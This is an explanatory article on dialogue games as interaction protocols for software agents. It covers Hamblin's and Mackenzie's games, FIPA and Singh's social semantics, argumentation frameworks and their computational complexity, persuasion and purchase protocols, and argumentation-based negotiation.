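# Dialogue games as interaction protocols for societies of software agents, and what they cost to compute

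## What is a dialogue game, and why do software agents need one?

A dialogue game is a set of rules that fix which messages the parties to a conversation may send and when, what each message commits its sender to, and how the conversation ends. Philosophers built the modern versions to study bad arguments between people. Computer scientists later adopted them as protocols (the public rules of an exchange) for software agents, which are programs that pursue goals and choose their own actions and messages. Many agents linked by roles, relationships and obligations form an agent society. Much of the activity in such a society is talk, because agents with different owners have to bargain and settle disputes without a person stepping in.

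Dialogue games have little to do with the games studied in economics. McBurney and Parsons (2009) note in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* that dialogue games attach no payoffs to winning or losing, and that in some of them the idea of winning makes no sense.

For example, a shop's agent and a carrier's agent might have to agree on when a van will come to the shop on Thursday. The shop's agent proposes nine to ten o'clock. The carrier's agent challenges the proposal, which means it asks for a reason. The shop's agent asserts that the loading bay is free only until ten. The carrier's agent asserts that no van can reach the district before half past nine. The shop's agent then proposes half past nine to ten, and the carrier's agent accepts, which ends the conversation.

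Those six moves use four types of message, or *locutions*: propose, challenge, assert and accept. McBurney and Parsons describe a locution as a wrapper around the topic, so the same four would also work in a conversation about invoices. A *turn* is an unbroken run of moves by one party. Here every turn has a single move, though some games allow more. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of a speaker who concedes that a car has an airbag and in the same turn claims that the car is still unsafe.

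Each agent also has a *commitment store*, a public record of its commitments in the dialogue. After the third move, the shop's store contains the statement that the bay is free only until ten. Under a typical rule, the shop's agent would have to withdraw that statement before asserting that the bay is free at noon. The opening proposal binds the shop less, since proposing is weaker than asserting. The dialogue reaches *termination* at the sixth move, because the rules of this game let an acceptance end it.

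The acceptance also has an effect outside the conversation, because the carrier must now provide the shop with a van. This is a *social commitment*, one party's commitment to another to perform an action, and it gives the carrier an obligation and the shop a right. A social commitment is easily confused with an entry in a commitment store, but that entry may be only a statement about a loading bay.

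The carrier's agent asked for a reason, but the rules also allowed it to accept at once. An agent's *strategy* is its private method for choosing among the messages that the protocol permits. Prakken leaves strategies out of the definition of a dialogue system. The distinction matters in practice because a designer can publish a protocol but can't control the strategies that other people write for their agents.

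### From fallacies to a formal game

Rule-governed debate goes back at least to Aristotle, and medieval logicians practised a version called the Obligation game. Modern work on dialogue games starts with *Fallacies* (1970), by the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin. Hamblin called logic textbooks' handling of fallacies "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined" (quoted in McMaster University course notes on the book).

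Begging the question is a fallacy, yet formal logic counts it as valid. In "This slot is the best one, therefore this slot is the best one", the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true, but the argument gives the other party no reason they did not already have. Hamblin concluded that logic has to include the setting in which people put arguments to each other, and described three dialogue games in which fallacies of this kind break the rules. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, goes further and argues, partly from memories of Hamblin's seminar, that fallacies were never the main subject. He argues that Hamblin used them to introduce the larger claim that questions about logic look different once there are two speakers.

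Hamblin's formal device applies to software almost unchanged. It defines the legal dialogues as a subset of all possible sequences of messages, so each rule is a test on sequences. For example, the rule that a party must answer questions becomes the test that if the second-last message in a legal dialogue is a question, the last is the other party's answer to it. The three answers to a yes-or-no question about *p* are *p*, not *p*, and "I'm not sure". A program can apply such a test without understanding what *p* means.

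The commitment store also comes from Hamblin, who called it "a kind of persona of beliefs" and insisted that it need not match what the speaker believes. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who knows they are guilty but maintains their innocence throughout the trial. The defendant's store contains "I am innocent", and only the store matters in the dialogue.

Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, introduced the game called DC, which much later computing work names as its model. DC has five types of move: statements, withdrawals, questions, challenges, and demands that the other party resolve an inconsistency. Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, give its commitment rules in a form that a programmer could use directly:

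- Both stores are empty at the start.
- A statement by either party goes into both stores. Silence counts as consent, so a hearer who disagrees has to challenge.
- If a party states *q* in answer to a challenge to *p*, both stores gain *q* and also "if *q* then *p*".
- A challenge to *p* removes *p* from the challenger's store and puts "why *p*?" there instead, while *p* goes into the other party's store.

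These rules are enough to stop a circular argument. Suppose the shop's agent states that the morning is the best time, and the carrier's agent challenges this. The shop's agent answers that customers prefer mornings, and the carrier's agent challenges that too. The shop's agent cannot now answer that the morning is the best time, because DC forbids stating anything the hearer has under challenge, and the carrier's store still contains the challenge to that statement. A program can therefore detect begging the question by checking the store.

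DC also requires only limited reasoning from its players. A party that has accepted *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*" must answer for *q*, which follows in one step, but not for *r*, which takes two. Mackenzie wanted to model reasoners with limited resources, and the choice looks shrewd in hindsight because working out full logical consequence accounts for much of the computation in argument.

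As a protocol for agents, though, DC has gaps. Prakken observes that Mackenzie defined neither an outcome nor a rule for ending the dialogue, and that almost nothing keeps the parties on topic. DC's rules allow a dialogue in which one party claims *p*, the other claims *q*, and the exchange moves on to *r* and then to the withdrawal of *s*, even though these propositions are all unrelated. According to Prakken, most work described as based on DC borrows only some of its move types.

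### Six kinds of dialogue

A dialogue game that works well for settling a disagreement may work poorly for dividing a budget. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted human dialogues into six types in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and agent researchers have used their list ever since to say what a protocol is for.

| Type | Where the parties start | What each wants | What they share |
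|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One lacks an answer and believes the other has it | To gain knowledge, or to pass on or hide what it has | The exchange of knowledge |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | To find a proof, or to demolish one | The question, and a wish for an agreed answer |
| Persuasion | They hold conflicting views on a claim | To win the other over | An interest in resolving the conflict by talking |
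| Negotiation | Their interests conflict, yet they need each other | The best deal for itself | The need for some deal |
| Deliberation | Something has to be done, and their information may be partial or conflicting | To influence the decision | Responsibility for deciding |
| Eristic (quarrel) | They have grievances | To strike at the other and win in the eyes of onlookers | At most, an accommodation in their relationship |

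The informal descriptions can leave doubt about which type a conversation belongs to. In *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney made them more precise with a grid. Each of two parties believes a proposition, disbelieves it or has no view, which gives nine combinations. In two of them the parties already agree. In two they disagree, which calls for persuasion. In four, only one party has a view, which calls for information-seeking, and in the last neither does, which calls for inquiry. A similar grid for a single action has deliberation in place of inquiry. Negotiation appears only with two actions, in the cell where one party wants both and the other wants neither, because the parties then have something to trade.

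The grid depends on what the parties believe and want, and they may hide both. McBurney and Parsons make the related objection that only participants have goals, not the dialogue itself. An agent may enter a negotiation to delay a deal or to learn what a rival would pay. Real conversations also mix the types. A purchase may begin with a request for information, turn into persuasion about some feature of the product, and end in haggling. The talk about the delivery slot was a negotiation that included a brief exchange of reasons, which researchers call argumentation-based negotiation. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) lists five types added later, including dialogues in which one party commands another or checks what the other believes.

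### Why a message language was not enough

Agent designers already had languages for sending messages between programs. The US defence research agency DARPA had sponsored the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) from the late 1980s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, based its own Agent Communication Language (FIPA ACL) largely on Arcol, a France Télécom language. KQML and FIPA ACL both provide general message types, such as *tell* or *inform*, that can carry any content.

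Generality was the main appeal, but McBurney and Parsons also saw it as a weakness, because it gives an agent too many choices of what to say at each turn and makes the number of possible conversations enormous. As a rough illustration, if twenty message types are available at every move, a six-move exchange can take 64 million forms, not counting differences in content. With three permitted replies at each move, there are 729. DC is about that restrictive. Moore and Hobbes note that its rules never prescribe more than three types of response to an incoming move, which makes it easier both to check what the other side sent and to choose a reply.

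The other complaint was that Arcol, and FIPA's language after it, defined the meaning of messages by the sender's private mental states. In Arcol, an agent may inform another of something only if it believes it and can establish that the other does not. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, attacked this whole approach in 1998. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) restated his central point that such definitions do not suit most multi-agent applications, because there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents that different people built in different ways.

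When one agent informs another that it is raining, an inspector can't tell whether the first agent obeyed the standard without knowing whether it believed what it said. Most programs have no data structure labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists under that label may behave differently, so the inspector has to rely on the designer's word. A standard whose violations nobody can detect does little to help agents from different makers work together, especially in commerce, where sincerity can't be assumed. The belief conditions also rule out sensible messages. In Arcol, for example, an agent may not close a negotiation by repeating "so the price is five dollars", because it believes that the other party already agrees.

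Singh's alternative was to define messages by what they publicly commit the sender to. Auctions already work this way, since a bidder is liable for the price whatever they privately intended. In an agent society, a seller's role might carry the commitments to answer requests for a quote, to quote every buyer the same price within a set period, and to honour a quote if the buyer replies in time. Anyone with the message log can check all three without seeing the seller's code. The commitment store closely fits this need for public checking, which is the main reason a device from the study of fallacies ended up in software engineering. *Editors' Introduction* (Walton and Johnson, 2011), which opens a journal issue on Hamblin, describes the same contrast in philosophy, between a rational agent that privately updates its beliefs and two parties who go on record with what they accept.

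The argument against private definitions seems right for agents with different owners, but the case for commitment stores is a little weaker than it first looks. A store shows whether an agent is consistent with what it said earlier, and a consistent liar passes that test. Also, in one of Hamblin's own games both parties can keep withdrawing commitments for ever, so neither can build a case on what the other has granted. Some designers have brought beliefs back in, for instance by requiring that an agent assert only what it can support with an argument from its own knowledge. Prakken notes that such a protocol no longer has a public meaning, because whether a move is legal now depends on what the agent privately believes. But its designers can prove things about how dialogues turn out, which is hard to do without assumptions about the speakers. So some of the stronger theorems about dialogue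 games hold only for agents whose good behaviour no outsider can confirm. FIPA kept its language, and FIPA (2002) made the library of message types a standard.

### Which arguments survive

A protocol keeps a dispute orderly but does not determine which arguments should prevail. To determine that, most of the field uses a model that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. It does not represent what the arguments are about. It also has no speakers or turns, an omission that Walton and Johnson find in the argumentation research of the early 1990s generally.

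Three arguments about the Thursday van are enough to show how it works:

- **A**: a van can call at half past nine, since van 7 is available on Thursday.
- **B**: van 7 is not available on Thursday, since it will be in the garage.
- **C**: van 7 will not be in the garage on Thursday, since the mechanics finished with it on Wednesday.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Each attacking argument concludes the negation of one of its target's premises, which is called an *undercut* in logical models of argument. With only A and B, B is accepted and A is rejected. When C is added, nothing attacks it, so C is accepted, B is rejected, and A is accepted again. A new argument can thus revive an old one without directly supporting it.

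Castagna and colleagues give the exact definitions in terms of sets of arguments. A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set is *admissible* if all its members are acceptable with respect to it, and *complete* if it also contains every argument that is acceptable with respect to it. The smallest complete set is the *grounded extension*, and a complete set that is not contained in any larger complete set is a *preferred extension*. In the example, the set containing A and C is the grounded extension and the only preferred extension.

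The grounded and preferred extensions can differ when arguments attack each other. Suppose the carrier's records support B and the garage's records support C, so that B and C attack each other while B still attacks A. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one with A and C and one with B alone. An agent that relies on the grounded extension commits itself to nothing here, while one that only requires an argument to be in some preferred extension could defend either side. The designer's choice of standard affects what an agent will say and how much computation it needs to decide.

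### What "hard" means

Moore and Hobbes recommended dialogue games partly because the discipline of the rules should make machine dialogue "more tractable", by which they meant easier to build. The theory of computation defines the word more strictly. A problem is tractable if some method solves every instance in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. These problems make up the class **P**, which includes finding the grounded extension. One method accepts every argument that has no attackers, discards whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. Each round either settles at least one more argument or ends the search, so a hundred arguments take about a hundred rounds at most.

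The larger classes can be told apart by which answers have short proofs. **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a set of statements is consistent. An assignment of true and false to the basic propositions that makes all the statements true proves that it is. Finding that assignment may be hard, since fifty propositions allow about 10^15 assignments. **Co-NP** contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof. One example is whether some premises entail a conclusion, because a single assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false proves that they do not. An agent faces both questions whenever it checks an argument in the logical models, where an argument is a minimal consistent set of formulas that entails its conclusion.

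A contract between a shop and a carrier can illustrate the higher classes. The contract is a logical formula over yes-or-no terms, some set by the shop and the rest by the carrier. Deciding whether the shop can set its terms so that the formula is true whatever the carrier does is a **sigma-2** problem. Even checking a given choice for the shop is a co-NP problem, because it means confirming that no reply by the carrier makes the formula false. If the carrier goes first, deciding whether the shop can then make the formula true for every choice by the carrier is a **pi-2** problem. The two classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP and co-NP.

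Suppose the two sides now take turns fixing one term at a time until none is left. Deciding whether the shop can force the formula to come out true is a problem in **PSPACE**, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The computer can try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory for each. Planning what to say in a long dialogue has a similar structure.

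A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in the class. Such a result rules out a fast general method only if the class is larger than P. Whether NP is larger than P is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and it was still open in late November 2026. If P and NP are equal, then co-NP, sigma-2 and pi-2 also equal P, though PSPACE might not.

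Hardness also describes the worst cases as problems grow. The cases that agents actually meet may be small or have a convenient structure, and two agents sharing one van can quickly search every possibility. The opposite mistake, reading too much into a simulation, is just as easy to make. If simulated agents reach agreement after a handful of messages, that shows only that they needed few messages in that simulation. It doesn't limit how much work each agent did between messages, or what would happen with ten times as many arguments.

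## How is a dialogue game written as a protocol?

People who discuss a delivery slot rely on habit to know whose turn it is and when the conversation is over. Programs need explicit rules for all of this. McBurney and Parsons list seven kinds of rule that a designer has to supply:

- **Commencement:** when a dialogue begins.
- **Locutions:** which types of message exist.
- **Combination of locutions:** when the rules allow, forbid or require a message. An agent may have to defend a statement once another agent challenges it, for example.
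- **Commitments:** what each message adds to the commitment stores or removes from them.
- **Combination of commitments:** what happens when commitments conflict. If an agent contradicts itself, its store might hold only the later statement, or keep the earlier one until the agent retracts it.
- **Speaker order:** who may speak next.
- **Termination:** when the dialogue ends.

### A small persuasion protocol

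In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, Prakken (2005) describes a family of protocols that let two agents argue over a claim using only five locutions. The protocols differ mainly in how much freedom they give the agents. The proponent defends the claim and the respondent doubts it. Every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other agent, either attacking it or surrendering to it.

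| Locution | When an agent may use it | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies | Change to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim *p* | As the opening move | why *p* | concede *p* | Adds *p* |
| why *p* | In reply to a claim of *p*, or to an argument with *p* as a premise | An argument for *p* | retract *p* | None |
| argue *A* | As the opening move; in reply to "why *p*", if *A* concludes *p*; or in reply to an argument that *A* defeats | "Why", aimed at a premise of *A*; an argument that defeats *A* | Concede a premise or, unless *A* answered a "why", the conclusion | Adds the premises and conclusion of *A* |
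| concede *p* | In reply to a claim of *p*, or to an argument as the row above allows | None | None | Adds *p* |
| retract *p* | In reply to "why *p*" | None | None | Removes *p* |

One argument can attack another, for instance by contradicting its conclusion or one of its premises, and defeats it if the attack succeeds. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the logic the designer chooses.

Both stores start empty. The proponent makes one opening move and the respondent answers it. After that, in the most liberal version, either party may move at any time. Neither party may reply to itself, give the same reply to the same move twice, or go back on a surrender. The dialogue formally ends when neither party has a legal move left.

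The dispute about van 7 could run as follows:

1. The carrier's agent claims that a van can call at half past nine, and this goes into its store.
2. The shop's agent asks why. Neither store changes.
3. The carrier's agent argues that a van can call because van 7 is available on Thursday. Its store gains that premise.
4. The shop's agent argues that van 7 is not available because it will be in the garage. Both statements go into the shop's store.
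5. The carrier's agent asks why van 7 will be in the garage.
6. The shop's agent has no answer and retracts the statement about the garage, which leaves its store.

The shop's store still contains the statement that van 7 is not available, although the only reason for it is gone. The shop can't withdraw the statement, because an agent may retract only what the other party has challenged, and a "why" challenge may target only claims and premises. Prakken acknowledges the underlying tension between replies, which affect one line of the dispute, and stores, which cover the whole dialogue.

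Agents rarely run out of legal moves, since a stubborn one can challenge the premises of every new argument. Prakken therefore defines who is ahead at any moment. A move is *in* if the other party has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is *out*. Otherwise it is out. The proponent is ahead while the opening move is in. In the example, the carrier falls behind at move 2, goes ahead at move 3, falls behind again at move 4 and is ahead from move 5, when the shop has to answer.

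### Rigid rules, free rules and relevance

Many protocols are much stricter than this. Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, in *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, describe one for persuasion that leaves the agents almost no choice. Agent A asserts *p*. Agent B accepts *p* if it can, otherwise asserts the opposite if it can, and otherwise challenges *p*. After a challenge, A states the premises of its argument, and B treats each premise the same way. Neither agent can retract anything.

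Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, in *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, add that an exact repetition of a message ends the dialogue. They prove that nested challenges then go only two levels deep, to a statement and to each of its premises. An agent whose premise is challenged has nothing further to support it with, so it can only restate the premise, which is the kind of reply that DC forbids. The dialogue ends once the parties have gone through the premises. Parsons and colleagues point out that an earlier, more flexible protocol could run for ever because it let an agent interject a question about any proposition.

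Strict rules end a dialogue quickly, but they prevent agents from repairing mistakes or trying a second argument. They can also produce the wrong winner. Suppose the carrier's agent argues that a van can arrive at half past nine because Ann will be driving van 7. The shop's agent replies that van 7 will be in the garage. The carrier's agent answers that it won't, because Ann is collecting it at nine from a town an hour away. It follows from the carrier's own statements that the van can't arrive before ten. But if each move may receive only one reply, the shop's agent has already used its reply to the opening argument and can't make this point. Prakken uses an abstract case of this kind to show that one-reply protocols can be unfair.

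Prakken's compromise is a relevance rule, under which a reply is legal only if it changes whether the opening move is in or out. The rule treats a surrender as if it were an attack on the same move, so agents can still concede and retract. The turn passes as soon as the opening move's status favours the speaker.

Suppose the carrier's agent relies on van 7, fails to show that van 7 is available, retracts that premise and offers van 4 instead. The shop's agent may attack the argument about van 4, but it may not add that van 7 is too tall for the loading bay, because the argument for van 7 has already failed and attacking it again would change nothing. If the carrier's agent later returns to van 7 with a better argument, the objection about the van's height may become legal again.

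The rule concerns only the structure of the dispute, so an argument like Prakken's own example, "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round", could pass. The rule also stops an agent from making two independent arguments in one turn. This restriction would be awkward in a parliamentary debate, for example, so Prakken offers a weaker version that allows two. The rule removes pointless moves but doesn't limit the dispute's length, since an agent can still challenge each new argument on which the claim depends.

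Prakken proves that the right party wins a finite dialogue if it contains no surrenders and the parties have made every relevant argument that their combined statements allow. The proponent is then ahead exactly when the statements still standing support the claim. These conditions are demanding for real agents, which overlook arguments and concede too early.

### Agreeing on what kind of dialogue to hold

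Agents may need to switch between types of dialogue, because a persuasion protocol is of little use for bargaining. *A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) allows for this with three layers. The lowest contains the topics, written as logical formulas. The middle layer contains the dialogues, each with a set of locutions, rules for combining them, rules for ending the dialogue, and functions that work out the commitment stores from the moves so far. The top layer contains *control dialogues*, in which the agents discuss which dialogue to hold.

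An agent that wants to negotiate over a delivery slot first asks the others to agree to a negotiation on that topic. A dialogue starts only if every participant consents. Every game has a locution for proposing a return to the control layer, which any participant may use at any time.

Agents can combine two dialogues, G and H, in these ways:

- **Iteration:** they repeat G a fixed number of times, perhaps once for each month's deliveries.
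- **Sequencing:** they finish G and then start H.
- **Parallel running:** they hold G and H at the same time, as air-crash investigators do when they split an inquiry into parts.
- **Embedding:** they pause G after some sequence of moves, complete H, and resume G where they left off.

A combination counts as a dialogue too, so agents can combine it with others in turn.

McBurney and Parsons illustrate embedding with a used-car sale. The seller tries to persuade the buyer that engine condition is the most important criterion after make. The buyer replies that only the seller can judge an engine and that mileage is a better guide. They leave this unresolved and turn to the next criterion. The seller argues for the number of previous owners, while the buyer thinks mileage and age are more important. The buyer then proposes returning to the control layer, and the two agree to open a negotiation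 inside the unfinished persuasion dialogue. The buyer will accept number of owners in place of age if the seller accepts mileage in place of engine condition. The seller agrees, the negotiation closes, and the persuasion dialogue resumes and immediately ends.

Walton and Krabbe, whose six types of dialogue the framework builds on, would not count this as a valid embedding. Their objection has some merit, because neither side has persuaded the other and the agreed criteria are a bargain. An agent that later took the result to be the buyer's considered view of cars would be mistaken. McBurney and Parsons would let the participants decide which combinations are acceptable. They also leave open when such dialogues are certain to end.

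### Three kinds of semantics

The designer must also define what the messages mean, and McBurney and Parsons compare three ways of doing so in their 2009 chapter. An **axiomatic semantics** gives the conditions that must hold before an agent sends a message and those that hold afterwards. The table of persuasion moves is a simple example. Its conditions are public, so a programmer could turn it directly into software that rejects illegal messages. FIPA's semantics is also axiomatic, but it uses the kind of private conditions that Singh criticised.

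This style can capture fine differences between messages. Fatio, a protocol that adds five locutions for argument to FIPA's twenty-two, has both *question* and *challenge*. Both oblige the other agent to justify its statement, but a challenge also obliges the challenger to justify its own doubts if another agent asks.

An **operational semantics** treats the agents and their conversation as one large machine. Each message or private decision moves the machine from one state to another. A designer can then search, partly with software, for states that the agents can never reach or in which no agent has a legal move. The designer also learns which decisions an agent must be able to make to take part. But describing those decisions requires assumptions about how agents reason, and the agents that take part may reason differently.

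A **denotational semantics** assigns a mathematical object to each part of the protocol, so that the designer can use existing mathematics to prove things about the protocol. McBurney and Parsons used one to generalise a result by the economist John Harsanyi about a bargaining procedure whose deals are Pareto-optimal (no party could do better without another doing worse). The method is useful only if the meaning of a whole statement follows from the meanings of its parts.

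### A complete protocol for buying and selling

*A Dialogue Game Protocol for Agent Purchase Negotiations* (McBurney, van Eijk and colleagues, 2002) presents a full protocol for buying expensive goods such as cars. Its model of the buyer comes from marketing research. A buyer first rules out every option that fails some minimum standard, as a traveller might rule out an airline with a bad safety record however low its fares. The buyer then weighs the remaining options against each other. Agents take part as buyers, sellers or advisors, and use eleven locutions.

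| Stage | Locutions | Main conditions and effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open | open dialogue, enter dialogue | Other business waits until at least one buyer and one seller have joined |
| Inform | seek info, willing to sell | Offers follow a request and must meet its conditions; they go into an information store |
| Negotiate | desire to buy, prefer, refuse to buy, refuse to sell | A buyer may compare only options already in the dialogue; nobody may refuse a deal it has agreed to |
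| Confirm | agree to buy, agree to sell | A buyer may accept only what a seller has offered it, and the seller confirms afterwards; each agreement goes into the speaker's commitment store |
| Close | withdraw dialogue | Any agent may leave at any time; the dialogue ends when no buyer or no seller remains |

The two kinds of store separate offers from promises. A seller that says it is willing to sell a car has not promised to sell it, so it can decline to confirm and doesn't need a locution for withdrawing the offer. Once both sides agree, each has a binding social commitment to the other.

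McBurney and colleagues describe the agents' strategies as eight decision mechanisms for buyers and seven for sellers. An operational semantics of 33 transition rules connects these mechanisms to the messages. For example, when a buyer decides to reject the options so far, it sends a refusal, which makes every seller reconsider its tactics.

In the worked example, a buyer and two sellers complete a sale in fifteen messages. The sellers offer five options between them, and the buyer refuses them all. The second seller adds two more. The buyer then reveals which two of the original five it prefers to the other three, which gives the sellers much more information than a refusal alone. In response, the second seller matches the first seller's best option and adds a new one, which the buyer takes.

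McBurney and colleagues prove that agents with these mechanisms can hold such dialogues automatically, but they count silence as a message, so a dialogue in which every agent waits forever also qualifies. The transition rules also allow a buyer to repeatedly search for a new option, find none and reconsider the existing offers, without ever speaking.

McBurney and colleagues also wanted rules that anyone could check from the agents' messages alone. They almost achieved this, but to open or enter a dialogue, an agent must have a potential need to buy, or be willing to sell or advise, and nobody can confirm that from the messages. A bigger gap for a protocol inspired by argumentation is that none of its eleven locutions lets an agent justify or challenge a preference. The researchers left arguments about preferences to later work.

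### Building a protocol from an argument scheme

A designer can also choose the locutions by starting from the arguments that agents will need. *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Multi-Agent Argument over Proposals for Action* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney) presents a protocol designed this way, called PARMA. It is based on an *argument scheme*, a template for a common kind of argument. In PARMA's scheme, an agent argues that in circumstances R the parties should perform action A to bring about circumstances S, which will realise goal G and promote value V.

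For example, the shop's agent might argue that the loading bay is crowded on Thursday mornings (R), so the van should come at six (A). The van would then find the bay empty (S) and unload in ten minutes (G), which promotes efficiency (V). PARMA has a separate locution for stating each part, and an agent may state a part only after committing itself to those before it. The other agent can ask about any part, and the speaker must then state that part or admit that it doesn't know.

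The template also helps to show what could be wrong with a proposal. Atkinson and colleagues identify fifteen kinds of attack, with 34 variants in all, and suggest how the parties might settle each kind:

- The carrier's agent says that the bay is not crowded on Thursdays. Somebody can go and look.
- It says that the van would have to wait outside, since nobody unlocks the bay before seven. This is a question of cause and effect.
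- It says that unloading at six would wake the neighbours. The two sides may agree on all the facts here and still differ over whether efficiency matters more than the neighbours' sleep.

When an agent attacks part of a proposal, the proposer either accepts the denial, which commits it to the opposite, or rejects it, which leaves the two in disagreement. The protocol is good at locating the exact point in dispute. Resolving a difference over values may require another kind of dialogue, which Atkinson and colleagues leave to future work.

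They also outline a denotational semantics in which circumstances are objects and actions are arrows between them. Saying that the van would not find an empty bay means denying that an arrow leads from R to S. This model is elegant but large, since twenty true-or-false propositions already give about a million possible circumstances. Their more modest Java program checks the preconditions of each move while two people argue, and leaves the choice of moves to them. Medellin-Gasque, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Co-operative Plan Proposals*, later built a protocol for discussing whole plans from a similar scheme.

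### What a good protocol should offer

McBurney, Parsons and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge proposed thirteen desirable properties for these protocols. For example, a dialogue should have a stated purpose, agents should be able to pursue their own aims within it, any qualified agent should be able to join, and everyone should know the rules in advance. A protocol should also be fair and simple, encourage agents to reach a resolution, discourage disruption, and let participants change their minds. The three assessed several protocols and FIPA ACL against the list, and McBurney and Parsons report that none met it fully.

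Some desirable properties of a protocol conflict. An agent that changes its mind needs to be able to retract what it said, but a disruptive agent can use retraction to prolong a dispute. Parsons and colleagues' persuasion protocol avoids this problem by leaving out retraction, but this gives agents no way to admit a mistake. PARMA's many kinds of attack help agents pinpoint a disagreement, but they make the protocol less simple because agents have more options at each turn. Some protocols set conditions on what agents believe, which makes outcomes easier to predict but is hard to reconcile with openness to all agents.

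How to settle these conflicts depends partly on whether the participants are people or programs. Prakken observes that a designer can often leave much to people's good sense and cooperation. Self-interested programs, however, may search every permitted move for a way to avoid losing, so a designer may have to turn conventions such as "do not challenge too much" into explicit rules.

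## What does arguing add to negotiation?

Bargaining agents usually exchange offers and refusals without giving reasons, and this is enough for many deals. The case for argumentation-based negotiation (ABN) is that agents otherwise miss some deals because neither knows why the other refused.

### Three ways to automate bargaining

The game-theoretic approach treats a negotiation as a game with payoffs. The designer looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, and can sometimes choose the rules so that selfish agents reach a good outcome. This works only under the strong assumptions that the agents know each other's payoffs, or at least how probable the various payoffs are, and that they can compute their best move without using time or resources. When agents lack information, game theorists often add a stage in which everyone reveals it.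 As Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010) point out in *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*, that stage can require a great deal of computation and communication. Negotiators also rarely want to reveal the highest price they would pay.

The heuristic approach uses rules of thumb instead. An agent might open high, concede a little each round, and estimate the other side's limit from the offers it receives. This takes less knowledge and computation. But the deals may fall short of the best available, and the designer usually has to run simulations to see how well the rules work.

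Both approaches normally assume that each agent knows from the start how much it values every possible deal, and that nothing it hears will change those values. The survey *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) lists several ways this assumption fails. An agent may lack the information to compare two deals, or the time to process it. It may have no settled preference about an unfamiliar product. Its preferences may also rest on a mistake, as when it pays extra for a make of car it wrongly believes is safer. An agent that receives only offers is unlikely to discover the mistake.

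| | Game-theoretic | Heuristic | Argumentation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents exchange | Offers, or their full preferences | Offers | Offers and reasons |
| What they know about each other | Payoffs, or the probabilities of payoffs | Little; they guess from offers | Little; they can ask |
| Preferences | Complete and fixed | Complete and fixed | May be incomplete or mistaken, and can change |
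| Main weakness | Unrealistic assumptions | No guarantee of a good deal | More complex agents and protocols |

### A deal that offers alone would miss

In an example from Pasquier and colleagues, a buyer wants to rent a car for four days and will pay at most $250, but the seller will not accept less than $300. No price suits both, so a better way of making offers would not help.

The seller then asks what the car is for, and the buyer says it wants to drive to a conference in Sydney. The seller knows that flying is cheaper. The buyer had overestimated the price of flights, and it now buys a ticket for $250. The seller makes a profit of $100, as much as it would have made by renting out the car at its opening price of $400.

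In *interest-based negotiation*, a form of argumentation-based negotiation (ABN), agents discuss the goals behind their demands. The idea comes from advice to human negotiators. Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum argue in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* that because software agents adopt preferences in order to pursue goals, one agent may be able to change another's preferences by discussing those goals.

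An older example, in Parsons, Sierra and Jennings's *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, has no prices but sets out every step of the reasoning. One agent wants to hang a picture and has the picture, a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, but no nail. The other agent wants to hang a mirror and has the mirror and a nail. It knows only one way to hang a mirror, which requires a hammer and a nail.

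1. The picture agent asks for the nail and sends its argument: it intends to hang a picture, this takes a nail, and the other agent has one.
2. The mirror agent answers with an argument for keeping the nail, which it needs for the mirror. This argument *rebuts* the first one, meaning that it contradicts the conclusion and not, like an undercut, a premise.
3. The picture agent knows that a screw and a screwdriver will also do for a mirror, and it doesn't need either for the picture. It sends an argument saying so.
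4. The mirror agent adds the new method to its beliefs. Its argument for keeping the nail assumed that there was no other way to hang a mirror, so that argument now fails. It gives up the nail and asks for the screw and screwdriver, and both agents reach their goals.

If the picture agent had simply offered to swap the screw and screwdriver for the nail, the mirror agent would have had no reason to accept, because it didn't know what they were good for.

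The example depends on two generous rules: an agent gives away anything it is asked for unless it intends to use it, and it believes what other agents tell it. Rahwan and colleagues' survey notes that the first rule may not suit open systems, where a self-interested agent may want something in return.

### Changing beliefs and changing payoffs

Reasons of this kind change what the hearer believes or wants. In one of the survey's examples, a union rejects a pension plan. If it gives no reason, the management may waste time designing other pension plans. If it offers a *critique*, explaining that it wanted shorter working hours, the management can work on those instead. A *justification* supports the speaker's own proposal, as when an employee backs a request for a large pay rise by listing the year's achievements. The parties can also add new issues to the negotiation. For example, a manager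 who can't raise pay might bring up working hours.

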